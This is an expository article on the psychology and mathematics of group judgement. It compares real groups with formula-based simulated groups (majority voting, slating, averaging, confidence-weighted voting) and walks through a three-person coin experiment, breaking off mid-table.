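# Predicting a group's decision and confidence from its members' individual reports

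## Real groups and simulated groups: what is being compared

The psychology of group judgement studies how groups such as juries, medical teams and panels of forecasters arrive at one answer to a question that no member can settle with certainty. Groups usually answer more accurately than their members alone, although the advantage can disappear when members differ widely in competence. Much of the evidence, however, comes from groups that never met. Researchers collect each person's answer separately, combine the answers by a formula and treat the result as the group's judgement. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) lists such studies of medical diagnosis, criminal verdicts, lie detection and IQ tests. All of these studies computed group answers, and some also observed real discussions.

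An example from the same paper shows how much the prediction can depend on the formula. Three students must decide whether a suspect in a criminal case is guilty. Each reaches a verdict alone and estimates how likely it is to be correct. Student 1 votes "not guilty" at 76%. Students 2 and 3 vote "guilty" at 51%, barely better than a guess. The three then talk and give a joint verdict and confidence. A majority count predicts "guilty", two votes to one. A formula that weights each vote by its confidence predicts "not guilty" at 75%, because two votes at 51% barely offset one at 76%. It is harder to say what three real students would do. Students 2 and 3 may defer to Student 1 or outvote them, or all three may settle on "not guilty" at a cautious 60%.

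A real group is a set of people who discuss a case and give one joint answer, usually with a joint confidence. In a simulated group, sometimes called a nominal, virtual or dummy group, the members do not discuss the case, and a formula combines their separate reports into one answer. The formula is an aggregation rule, which Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, define as a function from a list of individual judgements to one collective judgement. Their opening example is Francis Galton's 1907 report on an English agricultural fair, where around 800 people estimated the weight of an ox. Galton put the estimates in order and took the middle one, 1,207 pounds, which the people at the fair had not agreed on as a group. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds.

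### Why researchers calculate

Researchers simulate groups largely because it is convenient. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* (2015), Wolf, Krause and colleagues had 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 radiologists. Those radiologists could form 166,650 different groups of three and vastly more groups of fifteen, too many for any hospital to convene. Wolf and colleagues instead drew groups of up to fifteen at random, 2,500 times for each group size and decision rule, and worked out what each group would have decided, so no radiologist had to read a mammogram more than once.

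Combining individual reports with a formula has other advantages. Specialists need not find a time to meet, and without a meeting there is no groupthink, the pull towards agreement that can spoil a committee's decisions. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, noted that a formula always produces a group answer and takes less of the experts' time. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, add that a formula avoids the egocentric biases that can impair discussion, and that jurors, doctors or investors in a hurry could readily use one.

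These are reasons for using a formula in place of a group, but they are not evidence that the formula behaves like one. A hospital that wants the best diagnosis should welcome a formula that outperforms its committee, but the same formula is a bad model for a psychologist who wants to know how committees decide. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not allow a direct comparison with the consensus discussions that European screening programmes hold when two readers disagree.

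A poor model also distorts what researchers conclude about discussion. Suppose real groups get 76 cases in 100 right and a majority count gets 67. If a formula that uses the members' confidence also gets 76, as it did in the experiment of Meyen and colleagues, the discussion may have helped only by letting members learn how sure the others were. Researchers who compared the groups only with the majority count could miss this.

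Telling these possibilities apart requires both private and joint answers from the same people. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Asher Koriat tested people alone and later paired them on paper, so these virtual pairs gave no joint answer to compare with the computed one. In Koriat's *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), two people sat in the same room, answered each item privately, and then had to agree on an answer. Each joint answer could therefore be compared with the one computed for the same two people on the same item.

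### Confidence, calibration and independence

Confidence here means the probability that a person or group assigns to their own answer being correct. With two options, it runs from 50% to 100%, since anyone who thought an answer less than 50% likely would switch to the other one. Meyen and colleagues give an example where the correct confidence can be calculated. A coin is either fair or biased so that it comes up red 60% of the time, and both possibilities are initially equally likely. Someone sees red, red, blue, red, red. A fair coin produces that sequence with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.13%, and the biased coin produces it with probability 0.6⁴ × 0.4, or 5.18%. The better answer is therefore "biased", and the evidence supports a confidence of 5.18 / (3.13 + 5.18), or 62%, though people may report a different figure.

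Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence, over a series of answers, matches the share that are correct. If a person gives a hundred answers at 75% confidence, about 75 of them should be right. If only 60 are, the person is overconfident, and if 90 are, underconfident. A person can be well calibrated without knowing anything, by guessing between two options every time and always saying 50%. Calibration matters to the formulas because they treat stated confidence as accurate. If a member says 90% but is right only 70% of the time, the formulas use odds of 9 to 1 when the record supports 7 to 3, and so give that member's vote too much weight.

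Independence is harder to grasp, because independent reports still tend to agree. Two people might each be right 70% of the time; *The Perceptual and Social Components of Metacognition* (Pescetelli, Rees and Bahrami, 2016) held participants near this level by adjusting the difficulty of the task. If the two err independently, both are right on 49% of trials and both are wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58% of trials, mostly because both are usually right. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time (49/58). If the second person instead repeats whatever the first one says, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time, so their agreement adds no information. A formula that assumes independence would return 84% in both cases.

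So independence has to be defined relative to the correct answer. Reports are independent if, given that answer, one member's report provides no further information about another's. Meyen and colleagues illustrate a violation with several radiologists who read the same X-ray. If the image is poor, it misleads them all, and in the worst case their opinions together contain no more information than one. Koriat's account of confidence suggests that this is common outside medicine too, because people with similar experience use similar clues, and on some questions most of those clues point to the wrong answer.

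### Why the private reports come first

All of this requires reports from before the discussion. Once people have talked, each report partly reflects the others' opinions, so a researcher who put post-discussion reports into the formula would be predicting the group's answer partly from that same answer. *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, a study of group estimation, found that the estimates of people in the same group were strongly correlated after discussion but not before it. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* similarly distinguishes the average of revised estimates from the average of initial ones.

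Meyen and colleagues cite earlier work which found that collecting individual reports before a discussion improves the group's performance. They also note that a numerical confidence scale can push people into formal thinking they would not otherwise do. The real groups in these experiments are therefore slightly unusual, because their members start the discussion with an answer, and usually a numerical confidence rating, already on record. A committee that just starts talking may behave differently, and experiments with private reports cannot show how.

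### Three standards of match

A researcher who has the members' private reports, a formula for combining them and the real group's joint answers can compare the simulated and real groups' average accuracy, their decisions on each trial, or their confidence on each trial. Average accuracy is the easiest to compute and the least demanding test of the simulation.

A real group and a simulated group can be equally accurate and still give different answers. In the data from Meyen and colleagues, seven groups judged twelve cases each, 84 in all, and both the real groups and the confidence-weighted formula were right on 64 of them (76.2%). Each series of answers therefore contains 20 errors. If the errors fall on the same 20 cases, the two series are identical, because each case has only one wrong option. If no errors coincide, the series differ on 40 cases, 20 where only the real group was wrong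 and 20 where only the formula was. Any even number in between is also possible. With 15 shared errors, for example, they differ on 10 cases.

Nor is a high rate of agreement impressive in itself. Two accurate deciders will often coincide by chance, as *Beyond accuracy (2020)* stresses in proposing a measure, error consistency, for comparing image-recognition networks with human observers. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, set out the calculation. Two independent deciders who are each right 76.2% of the time agree on 0.762² + 0.238² of all trials, or 64%. That is about 54 of the 84 cases with no connection between them at all. Error consistency subtracts this chance level from the observed agreement and divides by the most that could have been left over:

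error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The score equals 1 for identical series and 0 for independent ones. Two series that differ on 10 of the 84 cases agree on 88%, which gives (0.88 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.67. Klein and colleagues prove that when both deciders are equally accurate, the score equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other if the rest were independent. They also warn that the score is noisy. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, so 84 cases can support only a rough figure.

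Trials on which members privately disagree are the most useful for comparing rules. When all members privately favour the same option, every rule considered here returns that option, and the real group will rarely overturn it. Such trials raise the rate of agreement between rule and group without helping to distinguish the rules, and they can be very common. In Koriat's experiments, the two members of a pair agreed on 82% of trials (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026, *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*). On a task like that, most of the matches between a rule's predictions and the group's decisions would occur whichever rule was used.

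A formula that predicts a group's decisions may still not match its confidence, and a high correlation between predicted and actual confidence is not enough to show that it does. If the formula gives 70%, 80% and 90% on three cases and the group says 60%, 70% and 80%, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is ten points too high. Meyen and colleagues found a high correlation alongside a typical gap of 17 points. Confidence also shows how far off a wrong prediction of the decision was. If the formula returns "guilty" at 52% and the group says "not guilty" at 52%, the prediction is wrong, but the two probabilities of guilt, 52% and 48%, are only four points apart. A count of matching decisions gives this miss the same weight as one in which the formula and the group both gave 100% confidence.

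### Two baselines for group confidence

"Groups are more confident than individuals" and "groups are underconfident" can both be true of the same group, because each claim compares the group's confidence with a different number. Say three people privately choose the same answer, each at 70%. Their average confidence is 70%. If their reports are independent and calibrated, the odds multiply, and 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3 gives about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. Suppose the three talk and announce 80%. That is ten points above their average confidence and thirteen points below the calculated 93%.

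They are not necessarily too timid, because the 93% depends on their judgments being independent. If all three had studied the same blurred X-ray, their agreement might justify only 70% confidence.

The calculated confidence can also be lower than the real group's. If two people disagree, one at 70% and the other at 60%, their average confidence is 65%, but the formula gives the first person's answer only 61% because the two opinions largely cancel. A pair that announced 65% would match its members' average but exceed the calculated figure. Pescetelli and colleagues, who measured confidence by how much people bet on their answers, found that joint bets were larger than private ones after agreement and smaller after disagreement, a difference hidden by averaging across all trials.

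Experiments also differ in what they record as the group's confidence. Meyen and colleagues asked each group for one number. The pairs in Koriat's study, and those of Blanchard and colleagues, agreed on an answer but rated their confidence in it separately. Blanchard and colleagues had 105 pairs answer general-knowledge questions, sorted by how confident the members habitually were. In the condition with discussion, average confidence in the three kinds of pair rose from between 64% and 68% to between 66% and 72%. Accuracy rose much more, from between 72% and 75% to between 79% and 86%. Talking made the pairs more confident, but still less confident than their accuracy warranted. Blanchard and colleagues did not compute a confidence-weighted prediction, so their results can only be compared with the average-member baseline. Seaver also compared groups largely with averages, and found that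 four-person groups that interacted gave probabilities that were more extreme and less well calibrated than a simple average of their members' private ones. Meyen and colleagues did compute the confidence-weighted prediction, and their groups stated less confidence than it implied.

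## The aggregation rules and what each predicts

Suppose three people each watch a different sequence of red and blue disks generated by the same coin and judge whether the coin is fair or biased towards red. Person A answers "fair" with 81% confidence, B answers "biased" with 58%, and C answers "biased" with 72%. Meyen and colleagues designed this case for their experiment so that counting votes and weighting them by confidence would give different answers, as they do for the three students with the criminal case.

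### Counting votes

Majority voting (MV) assigns the group the answer that most members chose. If a vote for "fair" is +1 and a vote for "biased" is −1, the group's answer is the sign of the sum. Here the sum is +1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so MV returns "biased" without using the three percentages.

The mathematical case for MV goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which assumes that voters decide independently and are equally likely to be right. If each voter's probability of being right is above one half, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If it is below one half, larger groups do worse. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three voters and 71.0% with seven (Shapley and Grofman, 1984, *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*).

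MV doesn't give a confidence level, but Condorcet's assumptions imply one. Opposing votes of equal reliability cancel, so a two-to-one split provides as much evidence as a single vote. If all three people are right 70% of the time, confidence in the majority's answer should be 70%. Only the margin matters, so confidence should also be 70% for a 51–50 split among 101 such voters.

### Picking the most confident member

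Maximum confidence slating, or slating, makes the most confident member's answer the group's answer. In the example it returns A's "fair", and the obvious prediction for the group's confidence is A's 81%. That prediction stays at 81% whether B and C agree or disagree with A.

Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, proposed the slating rule and tested it on 38 students who judged which of two brief displays contained an odd item. Koriat matched the students by accuracy into 19 virtual pairs and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. These answers were right on 69.9% of trials, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair. When Koriat added a third person to each pair, slating reached 71.9%. Earlier researchers had attributed the advantage of real pairs on this task to free communication, but slating produced an advantage without any communication.

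### Averaging the probabilities

The averaging rule first converts all the reports to probabilities of the same option. B's 58% for "biased" becomes 42% for "fair", and C's 72% becomes 28%. The average probability of "fair" is (81 + 42 + 28) / 3, or 50.3%, so the rule narrowly returns "fair". If A had said 79%, it would have returned "biased".

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace averaging to a 1961 paper by Stone and perhaps to Laplace. They argue that it is defensible as a fair procedure, since each member's opinion has a fixed weight in the result, but not as a way of using all the evidence. For example, if three people each reach 70% from different evidence, the average is still 70%.

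When there are more than two possible states of the world, averages with fixed weights are the only rules that preserve unanimous opinions and make the group's probability for an event depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. This well-known theorem does not cover questions with just two options, so it gives no reason to prefer averaging for them.

The result also depends on the scale. Dietrich and List point out in their later paper that an average means little if the choice of scale is arbitrary, such as when experts could rate an earthquake on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. Converting the probabilities to log odds before averaging raises "fair" from 50.3% to 51.5% in the example.

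### Multiplying the odds

Confidence weighted majority voting (CWMV) first converts each member's confidence into odds. A confidence of 81% gives odds of 0.81 / 0.19, or 4.26 to 1. B's odds are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38 to 1, and C's are 0.72 / 0.28, or 2.57 to 1, both in favour of "biased".

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one option divided by its probability under the other. Both coins are equally likely at the start, so the odds before A's report are 1 to 1. If A is calibrated, A's report must therefore be 4.26 times as probable with a fair coin as with a biased one.

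Independence allows the three reports to be combined. Once the coin is fixed, the probability of getting all three reports is the product of their separate probabilities. The likelihood ratio for the three together is therefore the product of the three ratios. Reports for "biased" enter upside down:

odds of "fair" = 4.26 × (1 / 1.38) × (1 / 2.57) = 1.20

Odds of 1.20 to 1 are a probability of 1.20 / 2.20, or 54.6%. CWMV returns "fair" at about 55%.

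Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the procedure look like a vote. The natural logarithms of the three odds are 1.450, 0.323 and 0.944. A's counts for "fair" and the others count against it, so the total is 1.450 − 0.323 − 0.944 = 0.183. The total is positive, which favours "fair", and converting it back into a probability gives 54.6% again.

In general, let yᵢ be +1 or −1 for member i's answer and cᵢ the member's confidence. The weight of the vote is its log odds:

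wᵢ = ln(cᵢ / (1 − cᵢ))

Let S be the sum of the weighted votes, w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ. Then:

group's answer = sign(S)

group's confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−|S|))

The disks can be used to check the formula. Each red disk is 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 times as probable with the biased coin as with the fair one, and each blue disk is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. The three reports would be justified, give or take a percentage point, by 3 red disks out of 12, 8 out of 13, and 9 out of 12. Someone who saw all 37 disks would count 20 red and 17 blue, and 1.2²⁰ × 0.8¹⁷ is 0.863, which makes "fair" 53.7% probable. Meyen and colleagues give 54%. The formula gives 54.6% only because the three reports were rounded to whole percentages. So three people who each saw about a third of the disks can report one number each, and combining those numbers gives the conclusion of someone who saw every disk.

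Log odds rise steeply near certainty. A vote at 50% has a weight of 0, at 75% it has 1.10, at 90% it has 2.20, and at 99% it has 4.60. One member at 90% therefore exactly balances two opponents at 75%, and CWMV can differ sharply from averaging. If one person says "fair" at 99% and two say "biased" at 75%, averaging gives "biased" at 50.3%, while CWMV gives "fair" at 92%. At 100% the weight is infinite, and Meyen and colleagues set the group's confidence to 100%. If two members are certain of opposite answers, Meyen and colleagues discard both votes and let the third member decide.

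### Where the log-odds weights come from

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, ask which rule is best for people who share a goal but differ in ability, such as the heads of a firm's production, marketing and personnel departments. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, present the log-odds rule as a corollary of Bayes' theorem. They credit Nitzan and Paroush and an unpublished 1979 proof by Lloyd Shapley, and note that the same mathematics had appeared earlier in work on reliable digital circuits and pattern recognition.

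Grofman and colleagues illustrate the gain from log-odds weights with five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60%. An ordinary majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better two alone. Log-odds weights raise accuracy to 92.7%, because the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the other three decides when those two disagree.

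These theorems weight people by competence, the share of their answers that are correct over many questions, so a person keeps the same weight on every question and in every group. CWMV, as Meyen and colleagues use it, replaces competence with the confidence a person states on each case, so the weight changes from trial to trial. This is sound only if stated confidence is calibrated. Grofman and colleagues show that when nobody has stated a confidence and there is no record of correct answers, a person's rate of agreement with the majority can approximate their competence.

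The formula for the group's confidence has its own precedents in decision analysis. In *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris derived a multiplicative rule for a decision maker who consults several experts. In *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*, Bordley (1982) derived one from a set of axioms.

### Why pairs cannot separate the rules on decisions

With two people, CWMV always adopts the more confident member's answer. Log odds increase with confidence, so that member has the larger weight. When the two disagree, the sum S is the difference between their weights and takes the sign of the more confident member's vote. Averaging does the same, because the average probability of an option exceeds 50% exactly when its supporter is more confident than its opponent. MV ties whenever the two disagree.

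A pair that follows its less confident member therefore contradicts slating, averaging and CWMV, and a pair that follows its more confident member supports all three. Only the pair's joint confidence can distinguish the three rules. Suppose A, who is 81% confident, and C, who is 72% confident, decide without B. They disagree, so slating predicts a joint confidence of 81%, averaging 54.5% and CWMV 62%. If C had also said "fair", slating would still predict 81%, but averaging would predict 76.5% and CWMV 92%. So CWMV predicts more confidence than slating when a pair agrees and less when it disagrees.

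Pescetelli and colleagues compared four rules with the behaviour of real pairs: averaging, slating, always betting the maximum, and adding the two members' bets up to a ceiling. The rules accounted for the pairs' choices equally well but made very different predictions about joint confidence.

With three people, the rules can also predict different decisions, because two less confident members may together outweigh the most confident one. In the coin example, B's and C's odds multiply to 3.55, so A needs a confidence above 78% to prevail. A's confidence is 81%, so A narrowly outweighs them. The table shows this case beside one in which the two less confident members prevail.

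| Rule | A fair 81%, B biased 58%, C biased 72% | A fair 70%, B biased 65%, C biased 60% |
|---|---|---|
| MV | biased | biased |
| Slating | fair, 81% | fair, 70% |
| Averaging | fair, 50.3% | biased, 51.7% |
| CWMV | fair, 54.6% | biased, 54.4% |

The percentages in the right-hand column come from an example by Grofman and colleagues, who used them as competences. If B were at 55% instead of 65%, CWMV would switch back to A's answer and predict "fair" with 56% confidence. A small change in one member's confidence can therefore determine whether another member alone decides the outcome.

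A study of triads can benefit from this only if it includes the right mixtures of confidence. Meyen and colleagues used four combinations of sequences, and MV and CWMV give different answers in two of them. In all four, however, CWMV agrees with slating if participants report exactly the confidence that their disks justify, so the two rules could differ on a decision only when participants' reports strayed from those values.

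### What optimality requires

CWMV is optimal, meaning that no other rule using the same reports is right more often. This holds under conditions that real groups often don't meet.

CWMV assumes that the reports are independent. If three people have heard only the same clue, which makes one option 75% likely, CWMV multiplies their odds of 3 to 1 into 27 to 1 and returns 96%, because it counts the clue three times. For opinions based on shared information, Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling, which on a two-option question averages the log odds instead of adding them. Here it returns the correct 75%. If the three people had separate clues, geometric pooling would be too cautious and multiplying the odds would be right.

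In most groups, members neither judge entirely independently nor simply copy one another. Grofman and colleagues model members who copy an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. Suppose three people, each right 70% of the time when judging independently, all give the same answer. If the two followers each copy the leader half the time, that answer is about 80% likely to be right, compared with 93% if all three judged independently. Copying can also remove the advantage of size. If members of a large group are right 60% of the time on their own and each has a one-in-five chance of copying the leader, the majority's accuracy stays at about 60% however large the group gets.

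Dependence between members' votes can also make agreement a sign of error. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. A unanimous vote must then be mistaken, so the group should reject it. For more ordinary cases, they suggest grouping members whose opinions are linked into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then applying log-odds weights to the blocs.

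Slating also needs some independence between the answers. Koriat had people answer the same items twice, a week apart, and treated each person's two sets of answers as if they came from two people. The correlation between these two sets was 0.63, compared with 0.02 between the answers of two different people. On items that most people got right, the more confident of two answers was correct more often than the less confident one, by 2.7 percentage points when both answers came from one person and by 6.6 points when they came from two people.

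The two options must also be equally likely at the start. If the biased coin turned up in three cases out of four, three people who had seen no disks would each say "biased" at 75%, and CWMV would return 96% for a group with no evidence. The product should include the starting odds once, not once per member. Shapley and Grofman also assume that both kinds of error are equally costly. If convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one, a group should sometimes acquit a suspect it thinks is probably guilty. The calculated confidence remains correct, but the more probable option is no longer always the best decision.

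Poor calibration can distort the group's confidence without changing its decision. If every member's log odds are twice what they should be, S doubles but keeps its sign, so the decision is the same. In the coin example, correcting for this would lower the group's confidence in "fair" from 55% to 52%. Unequal miscalibration can reverse the decision. If only A is overconfident, and is right 70% of the time when reporting 81%, the evidence favours "biased" at 60%.

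The worst case is when higher confidence goes with more errors. Koriat included pairs of lines for which most participants picked the wrong line as longer. On those items, the better members of the virtual pairs were right 25% of the time, while the slated answers were right only 17% of the time. CWMV has the same weakness because it also gives more weight to the more confident person.

Members must also use the confidence scale in comparable ways. Suppose one person's ratings average 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another's average 65% with a standard deviation of 10. If they now report 90% and 80%, slating picks the first person, even though the second is 1.5 standard deviations above their own average and the first is only 1 above theirs. Koriat removed such differences by rescaling everyone's ratings to a common mean and spread before comparing them. In the first two studies,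 the raw ratings gave the same pattern of results.

That correction can make slating worse when one member is more confident on average because they are right more often. Bang and colleagues tested this on 29 real pairs whose members had not been matched for ability. They measured each member's sensitivity, meaning how well the person could detect small differences in the image. Rescaling improved slating when the weaker member had more than about 60% of the stronger one's sensitivity, and made it worse when the gap was larger. Both effects were small.

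People who talk to each other may learn to express confidence in similar ways. Blanchard and colleagues describe earlier work in which partners' wording for confidence converged over time, and the pairs that converged more gained more accuracy. A formula that uses private ratings cannot benefit from this convergence. Slating works with any ordered scale, including the five-step marker that Bang's participants moved along a line. CWMV and probability averaging need confidence reported as actual probabilities.

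### An optimal rule may still be a poor description

Even when all these conditions hold, a real group may have good reasons not to combine its reports as CWMV does. Members may think it fair to give everyone an equal say, a procedural standard that Dietrich and List distinguish from accuracy. Equal weighting also need not reduce accuracy much. Grofman and colleagues remark, citing work then in progress, that optimal weights do not improve substantially on a simple majority when the group is large.

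In the experiment by Pescetelli and colleagues, pairs would have earned significantly more by staking the maximum on every joint choice. They varied their stakes instead, and the rule that best described their bets, the sum with a ceiling, was less profitable.

A group that makes the same decisions as CWMV does not necessarily weigh its members by log odds. Shapley and Grofman show that very different weights can produce identical decisions. In their version of the five-person group, giving each strong member 26% of the vote and each weaker one 16% leads to the same outcome for every pattern of votes as giving them 47% and 2%. In the coin case, any weights that give A more than B and C combined lead to "fair". Decisions in a handful of cases are therefore consistent with a wide range of weights, and the group's stated confidence helps to narrow that range. Meyen and colleagues use both decisions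 and confidence, and allow for departures from CWMV by fitting two numbers, β for how equally a group weighs its members and γ for how confident it is overall.

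## Three people with independent evidence: the trial-by-trial test

Meyen and colleagues estimated β and γ from seven groups of three students, and each group judged twelve coins. Earlier studies had compared CWMV with real pairs, but as far as the team knew, none had compared it trial by trial with the decisions of a larger group.

### Twelve coins, three views of each

In every trial, the three students sat at separate laptops and watched different sequences of 11 to 13 red and blue disks. Each disk appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by a blank of the same length, so a sequence lasted less than three seconds, too fast for the students to calculate. The same coin had produced all three sequences, and the students knew that it was equally likely to be fair or biased towards red. Each student chose "fair" or "biased" and marked their confidence on a line from 50% to 100%. Griffin and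 Tversky had used this task with individuals in 1992 and found their confidence well calibrated.

The three then talked for at least 30 seconds before they could answer, and seldom for more than two minutes. The design met nearly all of CWMV's requirements, with separate evidence for each member, equal starting odds and confidence expressed as a probability. Shared evidence therefore would not explain a real group's departure from the formula here.

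The students received four euros or course credit, and each trial could add 60 cents for the group to split. A method called matching probability tied the chance of winning to the group's stated confidence. In its usual form, a computer draws a number between 0 and 100. If the number is below the stated confidence, the group wins if its answer is right. If the number is higher, the group enters a lottery with that number as its percentage chance of winning. The group has the best overall chance of winning when it states its true confidence.

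The penalty for understating confidence is tiny, however. If a group has a 75% chance of being right but says 60%, it loses only when the number falls between 60 and 75. This happens 15% of the time and lowers the group's chance of winning by an average of 7.5 percentage points. With a 60-cent prize, the average cost is less than a cent per trial.

Four combinations of sequences, which Meyen and colleagues call scenarios, came up three times each in random order. The three sequences rotated among the members, so nobody was always the best informed. The table gives the confidence justified by each sequence alone and by all the disks together.

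| Evidence | Scenario I | Scenario II | Scenario III | Scenario IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A's disks | fair 87% | biased 76% | biased 88% | fair 81% |
| Member B's disks | fair 70% | fair 51% | biased 54% | biased 58% |
| Member C's disks | fair 62% | fair 51% | fair 81% | biased 72% |
| All disks | fair 96% | biased 75% | biased 66% | fair 54% |

If the students had reported exactly these values, MV would have got scenarios II and IV wrong, while CWMV, slating and averaging would have got all four right. Meyen and colleagues report accuracy only for CWMV and MV, so a good score for CWMV is evidence that groups use confidence in some way, but much weaker evidence that they add log odds.

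### What counts as a correct answer

An answer counts as correct in this experiment if the disks favour it, whichever coin might have produced them. In scenario IV, "biased" is scored as wrong, although it has a 46% chance of being true. A group that used every disk perfectly would score 100%, but with real random coins it would be right on only about 73% of trials, the average of the last row. The percentages below can be compared with one another, but they mean something different from accuracy in an experiment with a factual answer, such as which line is longer or which country has more people.

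The scoring also complicates calibration. The 54% sequence in scenario III appeared 21 times across the seven groups. Students chose the favoured answer 86% of the time, with an average confidence of 62%. They look 24 points underconfident compared with the share of answers scored as correct, but they were 8 points overconfident compared with the evidence, which is the comparison that matters for CWMV.

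Across all the sequences, the students' confidence followed the evidence fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.73. Individual reports scattered around the justified value with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The students were overconfident when the evidence was weak and underconfident when it was strong. A line through their reports starts at 55% where the evidence supports 50% and rises by only 0.78 points for each further point of evidence. Meyen and colleagues mention two explanations for this common pattern, the hard-easy effect. People may expect most trials to be moderately difficult, or a scale that starts at 50% may draw their answers towards its middle.

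### Equal totals from unequal groups

Real groups and CWMV were each correct on 76.2% of trials, and MV was correct on 66.7%. MV would have scored 50% with exact reports, but the students' errors sometimes helped it. In scenario II, for example, the two members with almost no evidence could easily guess "biased" and so give the right answer a majority.

Meyen and colleagues list each group's results in an appendix, which shows how the two equal totals came about. The table converts their percentages into correct answers out of twelve.

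| Group | Real group | CWMV | MV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Total of 84 | 64 | 64 | 56 |

The exact tie is partly luck, because the differences in individual groups cancelled out. Group 3 got three fewer answers right than the formula and group 2 got one fewer, while groups 4 and 7 each got two more. Meyen and colleagues do not say how many individual decisions matched, but the groups and the formula must have differed on at least eight trials. Their decisions therefore matched on at most 76 of the 84 trials, and error consistency, which discounts chance agreement, was at most 0.74.

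The evidence for an advantage over MV is weaker than the published tests suggest. Meyen and colleagues report p = 0.016 from exact binomial tests for both comparisons, which is the value such a test gives when all seven groups differ in the same direction. In the table, real groups beat MV in four groups and tie in three, while CWMV beats MV in five and ties in two. Leaving out the ties, as is usual, gives p = 0.125 and p = 0.063. Their comparison of average accuracy gives p = 0.084 for real groups against MV and p = 0.030 for CWMV against MV. MV never came out ahead in any group, but seven groups provide little evidence about the size of the gap.

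### A confidence scale that includes the decision

To compare confidence on each trial, Meyen and colleagues converted every report into the probability it gave to the correct answer. A correct answer given with 60% confidence stays at 60%, and a wrong answer given with 60% confidence becomes 40%. On this scale, the real groups' confidence correlated with the CWMV prediction at 0.83 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94. The two typically differed by 17 percentage points (root-mean-square error).

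Because of the conversion, the correlation depends on matching decisions as well as matching confidence. Suppose a formula returns 75% on every trial, a group reports 65% on every trial, and they always choose the same option, which is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Every point then lies at either (75, 65) or (25, 35), and the correlation is 1, although neither confidence ever varied. A correlation of 0.83 therefore does not show that groups were more confident on the trials where CWMV predicted higher confidence.

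Real groups' confidence correlated less well with the confidence that the disks justified, at 0.71. This is expected, because a group can only discuss what its members think they saw, including their mistakes.

### Two numbers for the departure from CWMV

The 17-point gap could arise because groups weigh their members differently from CWMV, because they are less confident overall, or both. Meyen and colleagues add one number to the formula for each possibility. The equality effect, β, is an exponent on each member's weight, and the group confidence effect, γ, multiplies the total:

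S = w₁^β · y₁ + w₂^β · y₂ + w₃^β · y₃

group's answer = sign(S)

group's confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ|S|))

When β and γ are both 1, the rule is CWMV. When β is 0, every weight is 1 and the rule is MV. A β between 0 and 1 brings the weights closer together, so confident members count for more than others, but by less than their log odds imply. A β above 1 exaggerates the differences, and a large enough one lets the most confident member decide alone, as in slating. A γ below 1 lowers the group's confidence, but only β can change its decision.

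For each group, Meyen and colleagues tried every value of β and γ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.01 and kept the pair that made the group's twelve reports most probable. On average, β was 0.67 and γ was 0.53. With the fitted values, the typical error fell from 17 points to 11. Some of that improvement would appear in any case, because they measured the error on the same trials they had used for fitting. The correlation rose only from 0.83 to 0.84.

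Scenario IV, the case worked through in the previous section, shows what β does. Under CWMV, A narrowly outweighs B and C, and the answer is "fair" at 55%. Raising the weights of 1.45, 0.32 and 0.94 to the power β = 0.67 changes them to 1.28, 0.47 and 0.96. B and C now total 1.43 and outweigh A, so the answer becomes "biased". The answer changes when β drops to about 0.81. With γ at 0.53, the group's confidence in "biased" is 52%. The two versions therefore give different answers, although their probabilities for "fair" are close, at 55% and 48%.

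In scenario I, where everyone agrees, γ lowers the predicted confidence much more than β does. The weights for 87%, 70% and 62% add up to 3.24, which CWMV converts into 96%. Setting β to 0.67 reduces the sum to 3.05 and the confidence to 95%. Multiplying that sum by a γ of 0.53 reduces it to 1.62, or 83%. That is lower than the 87% member A would have reported alone, even though the other two members agree with A.

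Multiplying log odds by 0.53 is nearly the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 25 to 1 becomes roughly 5 to 1. If β is 1, a γ of 1 adds the members' log odds and a γ of 1/3 averages them. Averaging log odds is geometric pooling, which suits fully shared evidence. The estimate of 0.53 is closer to averaging than to adding.

The next table applies both numbers to the four scenarios, assuming that members report exactly what their disks justify. In scenarios III and IV, the CWMV column differs from the earlier table by a point because of rounding.

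| Scenario | CWMV | β = 0.67 only | β = 0.67 and γ = 0.53 |
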